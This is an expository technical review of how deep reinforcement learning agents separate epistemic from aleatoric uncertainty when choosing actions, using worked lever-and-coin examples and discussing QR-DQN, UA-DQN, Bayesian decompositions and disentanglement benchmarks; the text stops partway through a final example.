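# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in action selection: risk-averse choice and Thompson sampling in deep reinforcement learning

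## Values, returns and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses neural networks to estimate those rewards. It seldom knows exactly what an action will bring. Uncertainty due to having little experience of an action is called epistemic, and more experience reduces it. Uncertainty due to randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric, from *alea*, Latin for dice, and remains however much experience the agent gains. The agent can use epistemic uncertainty to decide which actions are worth trying next, while aleatoric uncertainty is a reason for caution when a bad outcome does more harm than a good one does good.

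### Rewards, returns and action values

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. This process is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The return Z(s,a) is the sum of the rewards that follow action a in state s, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The return is random, and its expectation is the action value Q(s,a).

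Suppose a game has two rooms and a discount factor of 0.9. In the lobby, the agent can pick up 4 coins, which ends the game, or walk into a back room for no reward. There it pulls a lever that gives 10 coins or nothing with equal probability, and the game ends. The return from walking is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 half the time and 0 the other half, so its action value is 4.5, compared with 4 for picking up the coins.

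Q-learning estimates such values from experience. After each step the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, is called bootstrapped because the agent builds it from its own estimate of what comes next. Suppose the agent wrongly estimates the lever at 6 coins and walking at 3. The target for walking is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is too high by 0.9, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 3 to 3.24. An error in the back room's estimates therefore affects the lobby's. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of values with a neural network and trains it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Lockwood and Si (2022) point out in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*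 that taking the maximum tends to make the targets too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. An epsilon-greedy agent usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random, so it keeps gathering data on actions with low estimates. The trade-off is easiest to study in the bandit problem, which has a single state and several actions with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. Regret is the expected reward the agent loses by not taking the best action from the start. If one machine pays 10 on average and the agent keeps playing another that pays 5 on average, its regret grows by 5 with every pull.

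### Learning the whole distribution of returns

An action value of 4.5 could mean a certain 4.5 coins or a toss-up between 9 and 0. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes the two by learning the distribution of the return, Z(s,a). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm for this called QR-DQN. For each action, its network outputs N numbers, θ₁ to θ_N, where a DQN outputs one. Each number carries probability 1/N, and the i-th estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the value below which a fraction τᵢ of the returns falls. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and a perfect network would output 0, 0, 9, 9 for the toss-up. The mean of these numbers is the action value, 4.5, and their spread shows how much the return varies. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles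 on Atari games.

The network learns these numbers through the quantile loss. Let z be a sampled return, θ the current estimate and u = z − θ. Then

ρ_τ(u) = u (τ − 1[u < 0])

where 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the sample falls below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A sample one coin above the estimate costs τ, and a sample one coin below it costs 1 − τ. At the level 0.875, a miss on the high side of the estimate therefore costs seven times as much as a miss on the low side. Each high sample pushes the estimate up in proportion to τ and each low sample pushes it down in proportion to 1 − τ. For a continuous distribution the pushes balance when τ P(Z > θ) = (1 − τ) P(Z < θ), which holds exactly when a fraction τ of the returns lies below θ. In practice QR-DQN usually runs with a version of the loss that rounds off the kink at zero.

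The samples are bootstrapped targets again, now N of them at a time:

r + γ θⱼ(s′,a′), for j = 1, …, N

Here a′ is the action with the highest mean in the next state. The loss compares each target with each of the N estimates for the current state and action, then averages over the targets and sums over the estimates. In the two-room game, the lever's list 0, 0, 10, 10 becomes the targets 0, 0, 9, 9 for walking. In 2017, QR-DQN reached a median best score of 211% of a human baseline over 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN. QR-DQN still chose actions by their means, so the gain came from better learning, not from caution about risk.

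Dabney and colleagues state that the distribution describes randomness in the returns and is not designed to capture uncertainty about the estimate. The network outputs N numbers even for an action the agent has never taken, with no indication that they are guesses.

### The two definitions

Suppose the back room also has a second lever, and the agent can make as many pulls as it likes. It has pulled the old lever 10,000 times and received 10 coins on half of those pulls. It has never pulled the new lever, but it knows that the lever pays the same amount every time, either 0 or 10 coins, and considers the two amounts equally likely. For the next pull of either lever, the agent therefore forecasts even odds of 10 coins or nothing.

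In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. They also show why a single probability hides this difference. A forecaster gives heads a probability of one half when the coin is known to be fair, and also when its bias is completely unknown and the forecaster averages over every possible bias.

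To separate the two, let M stand for a full description of the environment: every payment probability and every transition probability. The agent's posterior is its probability distribution over possible descriptions M, given the data so far. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance that the return would still have if the agent knew M, averaged over the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the expected return from one plausible M to another; in other words, it is uncertainty about the action value itself. The law of total variance says that the two add up to the whole. In words, the variance of the return equals the average variance within models plus the variance of the averages between models. In symbols:

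Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M])

The levers come out at opposite ends.

| | Old lever | New lever |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment of the next pull | 5 | 5 |
| Aleatoric term | about 25 | 0 |
| Epistemic term | about 0.0025 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the total over 100 pulls | about 50 | 500 |

The last row shows why the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters even if you only want a forecast. Good and bad pulls of the old lever largely cancel out, whereas the new lever pays either 1,000 coins in total or nothing. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) likewise warned structural engineers that ignorance of a factor shared by several random events makes those events depend on one another, and that an analysis can miss this dependence if it treats the ignorance as chance.

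*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) applies the law to the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies it to the return of a state-action pair in automated driving. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, starts instead from the expected reward and the expected next state, and takes the variance of each over the agent's beliefs. For a simple table-based model, it proves that the next-state term shrinks with the number of visits n, at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n².

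Variance is one of several possible measures of uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues also give a split that uses entropy, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the measure should follow from the decision at hand. Squared error leads to variance, while scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome leads to entropy. Variance suits an agent that estimates expected returns, but it works less well as a measure of risk because an unusually good return raises it just as an unusually bad one does.

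### Why ignorance and randomness call for different behaviour

Suppose the agent has 100 pulls left and ignores discounting. If it stays with the old lever, it expects 500 coins. If it tries the new lever once, there is a 50% chance that it finds a payment of 10 and collects 1,000 coins in all, and a 50% chance that it finds nothing and returns to the old lever for the other 99 pulls, collecting 495. The average is 747.5 coins. If the agent gave the new lever only a 10% chance of paying, the expected payment would be 1 coin against the old lever's 5. A greedy agent would therefore never try the new lever, even though one trial would raise the expected total from 500 to 545.5.

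Reducing epistemic uncertainty is useful when an agent can act on what it learns. With only one pull left, an agent that maximises its expected return has no reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to dispense with the distinction when a decision cannot wait. Exploration rules use epistemic uncertainty in various ways. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one value function from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it.

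By contrast, the agent learns almost nothing from an extra pull of the old lever. Lockwood and Si point out that an agent drawn to uncertainty of any kind will keep returning to noisy parts of its environment that it already understands. Randomness can change how an agent ranks actions if its objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Offered a guaranteed 4 coins instead of a pull, an agent that maximises its average return still pulls the old lever. An agent with a bill of 3 coins due at once may do better taking the 4, and observing another 10,000 pulls would not change that. Maximising CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction of returns, is one way to build in such a preference.

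*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) describes UA-DQN, an agent that subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from an action's estimated value and explores by sampling in proportion to epistemic uncertainty. Treating the two uncertainties differently is a design choice. When mistakes are irreversible, epistemic uncertainty is also a reason for caution, because trying an unfamiliar action can be dangerous.

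### Cases that move the line

The levers were easy to sort because the example fixed what the agent sees and what it considers possible. Suppose the old lever pays 10 when a lamp behind a panel is on and nothing when it is off. An agent that cannot see the lamp faces a fair gamble. If the state includes the lamp, the gamble disappears, but the agent has two situations to learn about instead of one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same trade-off for classifiers, where another input feature can lower aleatoric uncertainty by separating two classes that overlapped, but raises epistemic uncertainty because the richer model needs more data.

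Lockwood and Si class the "fog of war" in the game StarCraft II, which hides the opponent's moves, as aleatoric, because no amount of training lets an agent see through it. This is right as long as the observation is fixed, but a player can send a scout to see more. The ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* raises the same difficulty for a chatbot that can ask the user a follow-up question. Its uncertainty about a missing fact is irreducible at a given point in the conversation but reducible over the whole conversation. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen let the modeller decide, and say an uncertainty should be called epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, say that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

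This affects how the agent chooses actions. Suppose the agent can open the panel before each pull, and can take a certain 4 coins instead of pulling. With the panel shut, it can earn at most 5 coins on average. With the panel open, it pulls when the lamp is on and takes the 4 coins when it is off, for an average of 7, so looking is worth up to 2 coins. But if M contains only the rules of the game, which the agent knows perfectly, the lamp's current state counts as chance, and an exploration rule based only on the epistemic term gives the agent no reason to look.

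An observation can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with an unknown fixed bit J, an independent fair coin toss Y, and a sensor that reports whether the two differ. Before the report, the uncertainty about Y is one bit and all aleatoric, because knowing J would not help predict Y. After the report, it is still one bit but all epistemic, because knowing J would determine Y.

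The agent's model matters as much as its senses. If the lamp is in plain view of the camera but the network is too simple to use it, errors remain even with unlimited data. These errors are aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty is defined as whatever the best model in the chosen class cannot predict, but epistemic if it is defined as whatever the inputs leave undetermined. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take the second view, and add that this kind of error nearly vanishes for very flexible models such as deep networks, leaving the uncertainty that comes from sparse data.

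Some randomness comes from the agent itself. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 10 and the other always gives 0, and the agent knows this. Under a greedy policy, walking from the lobby for a single pull returns 9 with certainty. Under an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, the agent pulls the wrong lever 5% of the time, and the variance of the return is about 3.85, even though the environment is deterministic and the agent has nothing left to learn. More data cannot reduce that variance, so by the definition it is aleatoric, but the agent could remove it by setting ε to zero. The agent cannot remove the randomness of the "sticky actions" that Lockwood and Si describe, where benchmark designers make Atari games less predictable by sometimes repeating the previous action whatever the agent chooses. QR-DQN's target assumes the greedy action in every later state, so its quantiles leave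 out the randomness that the agent's later exploration would add to the return.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) extends the aleatoric label further. As the policy improves during training, the bootstrapped targets keep shifting, even in a deterministic environment. Özalp counts this variability as aleatoric because a network that learns a distribution represents it as spread. The label suits the algorithm, which uses the spread to correct overestimated values, but it fits the definition poorly because the shifting stops once the policy settles.

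Changing environments cause a different problem, because more data may not reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias only if nobody may swap the coin. Suppose that before each pull of the new lever, there is a 0.1 probability that someone resets its payment to 0 or 10 at random. An agent that has just seen 10 coins should expect the next payment to differ with probability 0.05, which gives a variance of 4.75. More pulls never reduce this variance, because the latest pull already provides all the useful evidence. The 4.75 is epistemic if M contains the lever's current setting, and aleatoric if M contains only the rule for resets.

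Finally, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data is informative about what is uncertain. Young proves this with an example of two regions. In the first, the labels are coin flips that carry no information, while in the second a hidden bit fixes the label. No number of samples from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one sample from the second removes it. Likewise, a million more pulls of the old lever would not reduce the uncertainty about the untried one. Young also shows that when only a small share η of the samples comes from the informative region, the uncertainty barely falls until the agent has collected on the order of 1/η samples. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 that prefers the old lever tries the new one about once in 200 pulls, and a greedy agent with the same preference never does. Bickford Smith and colleagues accordingly hold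 that the reducible part of an uncertainty has a definite size only for a given loss, learning method and policy for gathering data. The greedy agent's uncertainty about the new lever will never shrink, but it still belongs in the epistemic term because a single pull would remove it.

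## Separating the two uncertainties in a learned return distribution

The spread of a QR-DQN's quantiles can come from randomness in the returns or from errors that training has not yet removed. For example, the lobby always pays 4 coins, so a perfect network with four quantiles would output 4, 4, 4, 4. An undertrained one might output 3, 5, 4, 6, with a variance of 1.25. An agent that mistook this variance for aleatoric uncertainty would treat the safest option in the game as risky.

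Clements and colleagues try to separate the two uncertainties by comparing networks. Every well-trained network should learn the same spread of returns from real randomness, while errors due to a lack of data should differ between networks.

### Comparing networks quantile by quantile

Let w be the weights of a network and qᵢ(w) the i-th quantile it outputs for a given state and action. To define a posterior over w, Clements and colleagues turn the quantile loss ρ_τ into a likelihood, in which a return z has a density proportional to exp(−ρ_τ(z − qᵢ(w))/σ_D). Minimising the loss then maximises the likelihood. With a normal prior on the weights, standard approximate methods can draw networks from the posterior. The constant σ_D is a length scale chosen by the designer. Halving it changes the posterior exactly as if the agent had seen every return twice, so the size of the epistemic estimate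 depends partly on this choice.

The two uncertainties are then

σ²_epistemic = meanᵢ [ Var_w(qᵢ(w)) ]

σ²_aleatoric = Varᵢ [ E_w(qᵢ(w)) ]

The epistemic term is the variance of each quantile across networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric term is the variance across the quantiles after each one has been averaged over the networks.

The two terms add up to the total variance because each quantile can be split into qᵢ(w) = mᵢ + eᵢ(w), where mᵢ is the average of the i-th quantile over the posterior and eᵢ(w) is one network's deviation from that average. The squared distance between qᵢ(w) and the overall mean m is then (mᵢ − m)² + 2(mᵢ − m)eᵢ(w) + eᵢ(w)². The middle term vanishes when averaged over networks, because eᵢ(w) averages to zero. The first and last terms give the aleatoric and epistemic terms, respectively.

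The same notation shows what goes wrong with a single network. The variance of its list is, on average,

Varᵢ(mᵢ) + E_w[ Varᵢ(eᵢ(w)) ]

The second part is extra, and it disappears only if a network's errors shift all its quantiles by the same amount. Clements and colleagues also check that all the uncertainty is epistemic without any data, because every quantile then has the same average under the prior, and that all of it is aleatoric with unlimited data, because the networks then agree.

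Computing these averages exactly would take many networks, so Clements and colleagues use two, A and B, drawn independently from the posterior:

epistemic estimate = ½ meanᵢ [ (qᵢ(A) − qᵢ(B))² ]

aleatoric estimate = Covᵢ( qᵢ(A), qᵢ(B) )

Both estimators are unbiased over draws of A and B. In the difference qᵢ(A) − qᵢ(B), the shared part mᵢ cancels, leaving the difference of two independent errors. The mean square of that difference is twice the variance of one error, which explains the factor ½. In the covariance, mᵢ appears in both lists and contributes Varᵢ(mᵢ). Every other term includes an error from A or B and averages to zero, because that error has mean zero regardless of what multiplies it.

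Suppose network A outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and network B outputs 2, 2, 6, 6. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4 and 0. Their mean is 2, and half of that gives an epistemic estimate of 1. The outputs of A and B have means of 3 and 4. The products of their deviations from those means are 6, 2, 2 and 6, which average to a covariance of 4, the aleatoric estimate. Using the variance of network A's outputs alone would have given an aleatoric estimate of 5.

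Averaging the two lists first, as the definition seems to suggest, gives 1, 2, 5, 6, with a variance of 4.25. This estimate is still too high on average because averaging two networks removes only half of the extra variance. Using the covariance instead removes all of it on average.

Clements and colleagues tested the estimates on a toy dataset, using two networks that each predicted 50 quantiles. The epistemic estimate was small near the data and large far from it, while the aleatoric estimate matched the noise in the data.

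### Limits of the two-network estimates

Clements and colleagues state their result for the standard deviations, but the proof covers only the variances. This matters because UA-DQN's risk penalty uses the standard deviation. If the covariance is 1 or 9 with equal probability, its average is 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24, but the square roots of 1 and 9 average only 2. The penalty is therefore too small on average, even when the variance estimate is unbiased.

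The covariance can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root. For the 4 coins in the lobby, one network might output 3, 5, 4, 6 and the other 5, 3, 5, 3, which gives a covariance of −1. When an action has no randomness, the estimate averages zero, so it must sometimes be negative if it is ever positive. Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate too high on average, so the agent slightly penalises riskless actions.

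The epistemic term poses a larger difficulty for exploration. Thompson sampling needs the posterior variance of the action value, and the action value is the mean of the quantiles. The epistemic term is the mean of the quantiles' variances, which is at least as large because errors in different quantiles can cancel when the network averages the quantiles. In the example, the two action values are 3 and 4, so half their squared difference is 0.5. By the same argument as before, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the action value, while the epistemic estimate is 1.

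Using more quantiles can widen the gap between the epistemic term and the variance of the action value. Clements and colleagues prove that the two-network estimates become more precise as the number of quantiles N grows, provided that the network's outputs are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated errors cancel almost completely when the quantiles are averaged. If each quantile has an error variance of v, the epistemic term is v, but the variance of the action value is v/N. With 200 quantiles, an agent that sampled action values using the epistemic term would use a variance 200 times too large and a standard deviation about 14 times too large.

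At the other extreme, all of a network's quantiles are too high or too low by the same amount. The epistemic term then equals the variance of the action value, but two networks give only one independent difference from which to estimate it. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of that estimate is about 1.4 times the variance being estimated. The assumption that makes the estimate precise therefore also makes it the wrong quantity for sampling action values. The paper does not state these consequences, which follow from the definitions. UA-DQN multiplies the epistemic term by a constant, which can correct the excess only if the excess is the same for every action.

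Clements and colleagues point out that if both networks overestimate every quantile, which can happen when outputs are correlated, their disagreement will probably understate the epistemic uncertainty. In theory, the outputs of an infinitely wide Bayesian network are uncorrelated. To test how far this holds for finite networks, they compared one network with 20 outputs against an ensemble of 20 networks on a toy regression problem. With 10 neurons per hidden layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and its uncertainty estimates were poor. With 100 neurons, its estimates came close to the ensemble's. Widening the network makes the estimate more stable, but by the calculation above it also moves the epistemic term further from the variance of the action value.

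### Splitting the mean from the spread

The law of total variance in the previous section also works on the same two lists, but it divides the uncertainty into the variance of the mean between models and the average variance within them.

| Networks A and B | Clements and colleagues | Law of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 4 | 4.5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

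The two splits treat uncertainty about the shape of the distribution differently. Suppose an agent knows that a lever pays 5 coins on average, but thinks it equally likely that the lever always pays 5 and that it pays 0 or 10 at random. One plausible network outputs 5, 5, 5, 5 and the other 0, 0, 10, 10. The law of total variance gives an epistemic variance of 0, because the mean is known, and an aleatoric variance of 12.5. Clements and colleagues' definitions give 6.25 for each. The zero is the better guide to exploration for an agent that cares only about average returns, since it has nothing to learn from this lever. Clements and colleagues' epistemic term is useful to a risk-averse agent, which would want to know whether the payout varies.

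By the law of total variance, a single network drawn from the exact posterior does not, on average, overstate aleatoric uncertainty, because the average variance within a network is the aleatoric term. The claim that it is biased depends on counting uncertainty about the distribution's shape as epistemic. That claim is stronger for real networks, which are rarely exact draws from the posterior. If an undertrained network outputs 3, 5, 4, 6 for a fixed payment, the differences may come from its random initial weights rather than from any evidence in the data that the payment varies.

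The Bayesian neural network in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, to which Depeweg and colleagues apply the law of total variance, computes an outcome as

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where x is the input, W the weights, ε a little Gaussian noise and z a hidden random input drawn afresh for each data point. The hidden input lets the network represent noise of almost any shape, including outcomes that fall into two separate clusters. Holding W fixed and redrawing z and ε produces the aleatoric spread. Redrawing W from the posterior shows how the mean and the spread change between plausible models.

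The same sampling can also separate the two uncertainties using entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy with the weights W held fixed. If the posterior is exact, this difference is the mutual information between the outcome and W, which is how much one observation is expected to reveal about W.

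Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on problems with complicated noise. In a simulated river called the wet-chicken problem, an agent that drifts over one edge returns to the start. The data, 7,500 recorded moves, were scarcest in another corner, but the epistemic estimate was highest near that edge because the abrupt return makes the dynamics harder to learn there. They then compared ways of choosing which data to collect next, over 150 rounds and five repeats. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18 on the river problem, compared with 0.57 for choosing by total uncertainty. On a problem with two clusters of outcomes, the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because epistemic and total uncertainty rose in the same places.

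The split also depended on how Depeweg and colleagues approximated the posterior. Their preferred method agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as a benchmark for accuracy, but variational Bayes, a common method that needs less computation, did not. The model predicts the next state, so an agent has to simulate many steps to get a distribution of returns. They do this to build a risk criterion for choosing policies.

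### How the estimates behave during training

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out four requirements for judging whether such estimates behave sensibly while an agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains in one environment, and be higher in a very different environment. An agent that picks actions by sampling from its epistemic distribution should learn from less data, and cope better with new environments, than one that samples from its aleatoric distribution.

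They added four methods from supervised learning to a DQN:

- Dropout switches off random parts of the network, so that repeated passes give different predictions.
- An ensemble trains several networks independently. For both dropout and ensembles, the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic estimate and the average predicted spread is the aleatoric one, which follows the law of total variance.
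- Deep kernel learning feeds the network's features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. It gives one uncertainty and does not separate the two kinds.
- An evidential network, here one called PostNet, outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. It estimates how densely the training data cover a state and uses this density like a count of past visits.

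The agents trained on three small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander) with five random seeds. Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while that of the other three methods rose or did not stabilize. PostNet and deep kernel learning detected states made of pure random noise very well, but dropout and ensembles detected them poorly. All three methods that separate the two uncertainties learned much faster when they sampled from the epistemic distribution.

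The last result is the most relevant to action selection because it shows that the difference between the two estimates affects behaviour. The falling curve is weaker evidence, partly because Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, which allows a comparison of trends but not of accuracy. In CartPole, returns also grow as the agent learns to balance the pole for longer, so an ensemble's networks may disagree more in absolute reward even as their relative disagreement shrinks. A density-based estimate like PostNet's can fall with experience whether or not the predictions have become accurate.

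### Adding the distance to the target

Disagreement between networks has the opposite weakness, since networks can agree and still be wrong. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, give the extreme case of an ensemble whose members all start with identical weights, so their disagreement is zero from the start, however poor their estimates are. A shared architecture or training rule can also lead networks that started with different weights to make the same mistake.

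To catch such errors, they replace the total variance with the average squared distance between the quantiles and the training target Θ. It splits into three parts:

mean (Θ − qᵢ(w))² = (Θ − m)² + σ²_epistemic + σ²_aleatoric

where m is the average over all quantiles and networks. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues count the first two parts together as the "target epistemic uncertainty". If every network outputs 2, 2, 2, 2 for the lobby's 4 coins, the disagreement is 0 but the new term is 4.

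The new term also brings some aleatoric uncertainty back into the epistemic estimate, because the target is a random sample. Suppose every network has correctly learned that a lever that ends the game pays 0 or 10 coins, and outputs 0, 0, 10, 10. When a pull pays 10, the target is 5 coins above the mean, so the target epistemic uncertainty is 5² = 25, even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

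Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use their estimate to decide which stored experiences the agent should train on again. Ranking experiences by target epistemic uncertainty alone worked poorly. They explain that the size of an uncertainty does not show how easily more data can reduce it, and the lever suggests a further reason. Their solution is to rank by

½ log(1 + target epistemic / aleatoric)

This formula gives the information gained from one noisy measurement when both the prior belief and the noise are Gaussian. For the lever, that is ½ log 2, about 0.35. A perfectly learned lever that pays 0 or 100 gets the same 0.35, even though its prediction errors are ten times as large. An agent using the usual method, which ranks by the size of the prediction error, would keep returning to the noisier lever.

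On 57 Atari games with three seeds each, an ensemble of ten quantile networks reached a higher median score with this ranking than with ranking by prediction error. Both conditions used the same ensemble, so the ensemble itself does not explain the difference. The comparison does not test the estimate as a way of choosing actions, because the formula affected only which memories the agent replayed.

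### The dispute over disentanglement

Some researchers doubt that the two uncertainties can be separated as these methods assume. Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a conceptual objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that the two terms are used for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and the average entropy within the models that are currently plausible. These quantities are equal only in special cases. The usual formulas compute the last one, which Bickford Smith and colleagues show can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data.

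Suppose a lever pays either 0 or 10 on each pull, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over the probability that it pays 10. The lever actually always pays 10, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is 0. Exact Bayesian calculation with the law of total variance gives the following.

| | After 1 pull | After 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Epistemic estimate | 5.6 | 0.6 |

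The aleatoric estimate, which is supposedly irreducible, falls by more than half in nine pulls. It is an average over what the agent still considers possible, so the agent's ignorance affects it too, and it falls along with the epistemic estimate.

This weakens the claim that the aleatoric number measures a fixed property of the environment. The split is still meaningful, because the law of total variance holds exactly for the agent's own beliefs. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, the mutual information used by Depeweg and colleagues was often a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but choosing data by it still worked better than choosing by total entropy. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, which is what matters over a short horizon.

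The other objection is empirical. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty in image classifiers. Twelve of them produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An agent with estimates like these would gain little from penalising aleatoric uncertainty and exploring with epistemic uncertainty, because actions that scored high on one would tend to score high on the other.

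Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the models have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data.

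Two benchmarks from 2026 partly answer this objection. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images that many people had labelled, and took the spread of the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. It measured true epistemic uncertainty as how much worse a model's prediction was than the best possible one. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image, the two true uncertainties had a correlation of 0.87, because the models made most of their errors on ambiguous images. Estimates that showed no correlation between the two would therefore have been wrong on this dataset. The 0.45 and the 0.87 do not contradict each other, because they come from different datasets and different measures of epistemic uncertainty.

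Paplhám and colleagues tested whether having estimates of both uncertainties helped a model decide when to abstain, using two datasets where the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties clearly differed. The best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% closer to the ideal decisions than the better estimate alone on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other. Current methods therefore failed to separate the uncertainties in the few cases where separation would have been useful.

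Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, studied regression (predicting numbers), which is closer to estimating returns. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise, so they could compute the correct posterior. Across the benchmark, true aleatoric uncertainty and true posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. For ensembles of neural networks, the correlation between the estimates was 0.36. Some other methods were far worse, and one reached 1.00. They conclude that entanglement is less severe than the earlier work reported, at least when posterior variance is the standard. Mucsányi co-wrote both this benchmark and the one from 2024.

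These results also weaken the case for using low correlation as a measure of success. *HybridFlow* (2025), a regression method, produced less correlated estimates than standard Gaussian-likelihood networks on three datasets and presents this as better separation. But if the true uncertainties are correlated, an estimated correlation near zero may be an error. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a more practical test, which checks whether the estimate that theory recommends for a task performs better on it than the alternative. Charpentier and colleagues did this kind of test in reinforcement learning when they compared epistemic and aleatoric sampling.

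Accuracy remains a problem even where entanglement is mild. Across Wizgall and colleagues' 17 methods, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. For the epistemic scores, the truth was defined as the posterior variance plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the correct posterior mean. Every method matched the posterior variance alone more closely than this sum. The estimates therefore reflected the uncertainty that remained after seeing the data better than they reflected the model's own bias, the kind of error that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' extra term is meant to catch.

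Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such bias makes aleatoric estimates too high and epistemic estimates too low. For instance, the lever in the earlier example pays only when its lamp is on. If the lamp is in view but both networks are too simple to use it, each will output 0, 0, 10, 10 in every state. The epistemic estimate is then 0 and the aleatoric estimate 25, although a better network could predict every payment. A risk-averse agent would avoid the lever even when the lamp is on, and its exploration rule would not lead it to try again.

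In all these benchmarks, networks train on fixed labels, whereas an agent's networks usually learn from bootstrapped targets. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term then measures only "one-step" uncertainty about the target, not about the whole return. It can still identify rarely visited actions, but two networks trained on the same targets may agree about an action whose later consequences the agent has never seen.

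## Representing uncertainty about long-run value

An agent can know exactly what its next step will bring and still be unsure where the path leads. Suppose the game now has three rooms in a row. In every room the agent can take 5 coins, which ends the game. In the first two it can also walk on for no reward, and in the third it can pull a lever that always pays the same amount, either 0 or 10 coins. The agent considers the two amounts equally likely. It has walked to the third room many times, but has always taken the coins there. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are its estimates for the plan of walking to the lever and pulling it:

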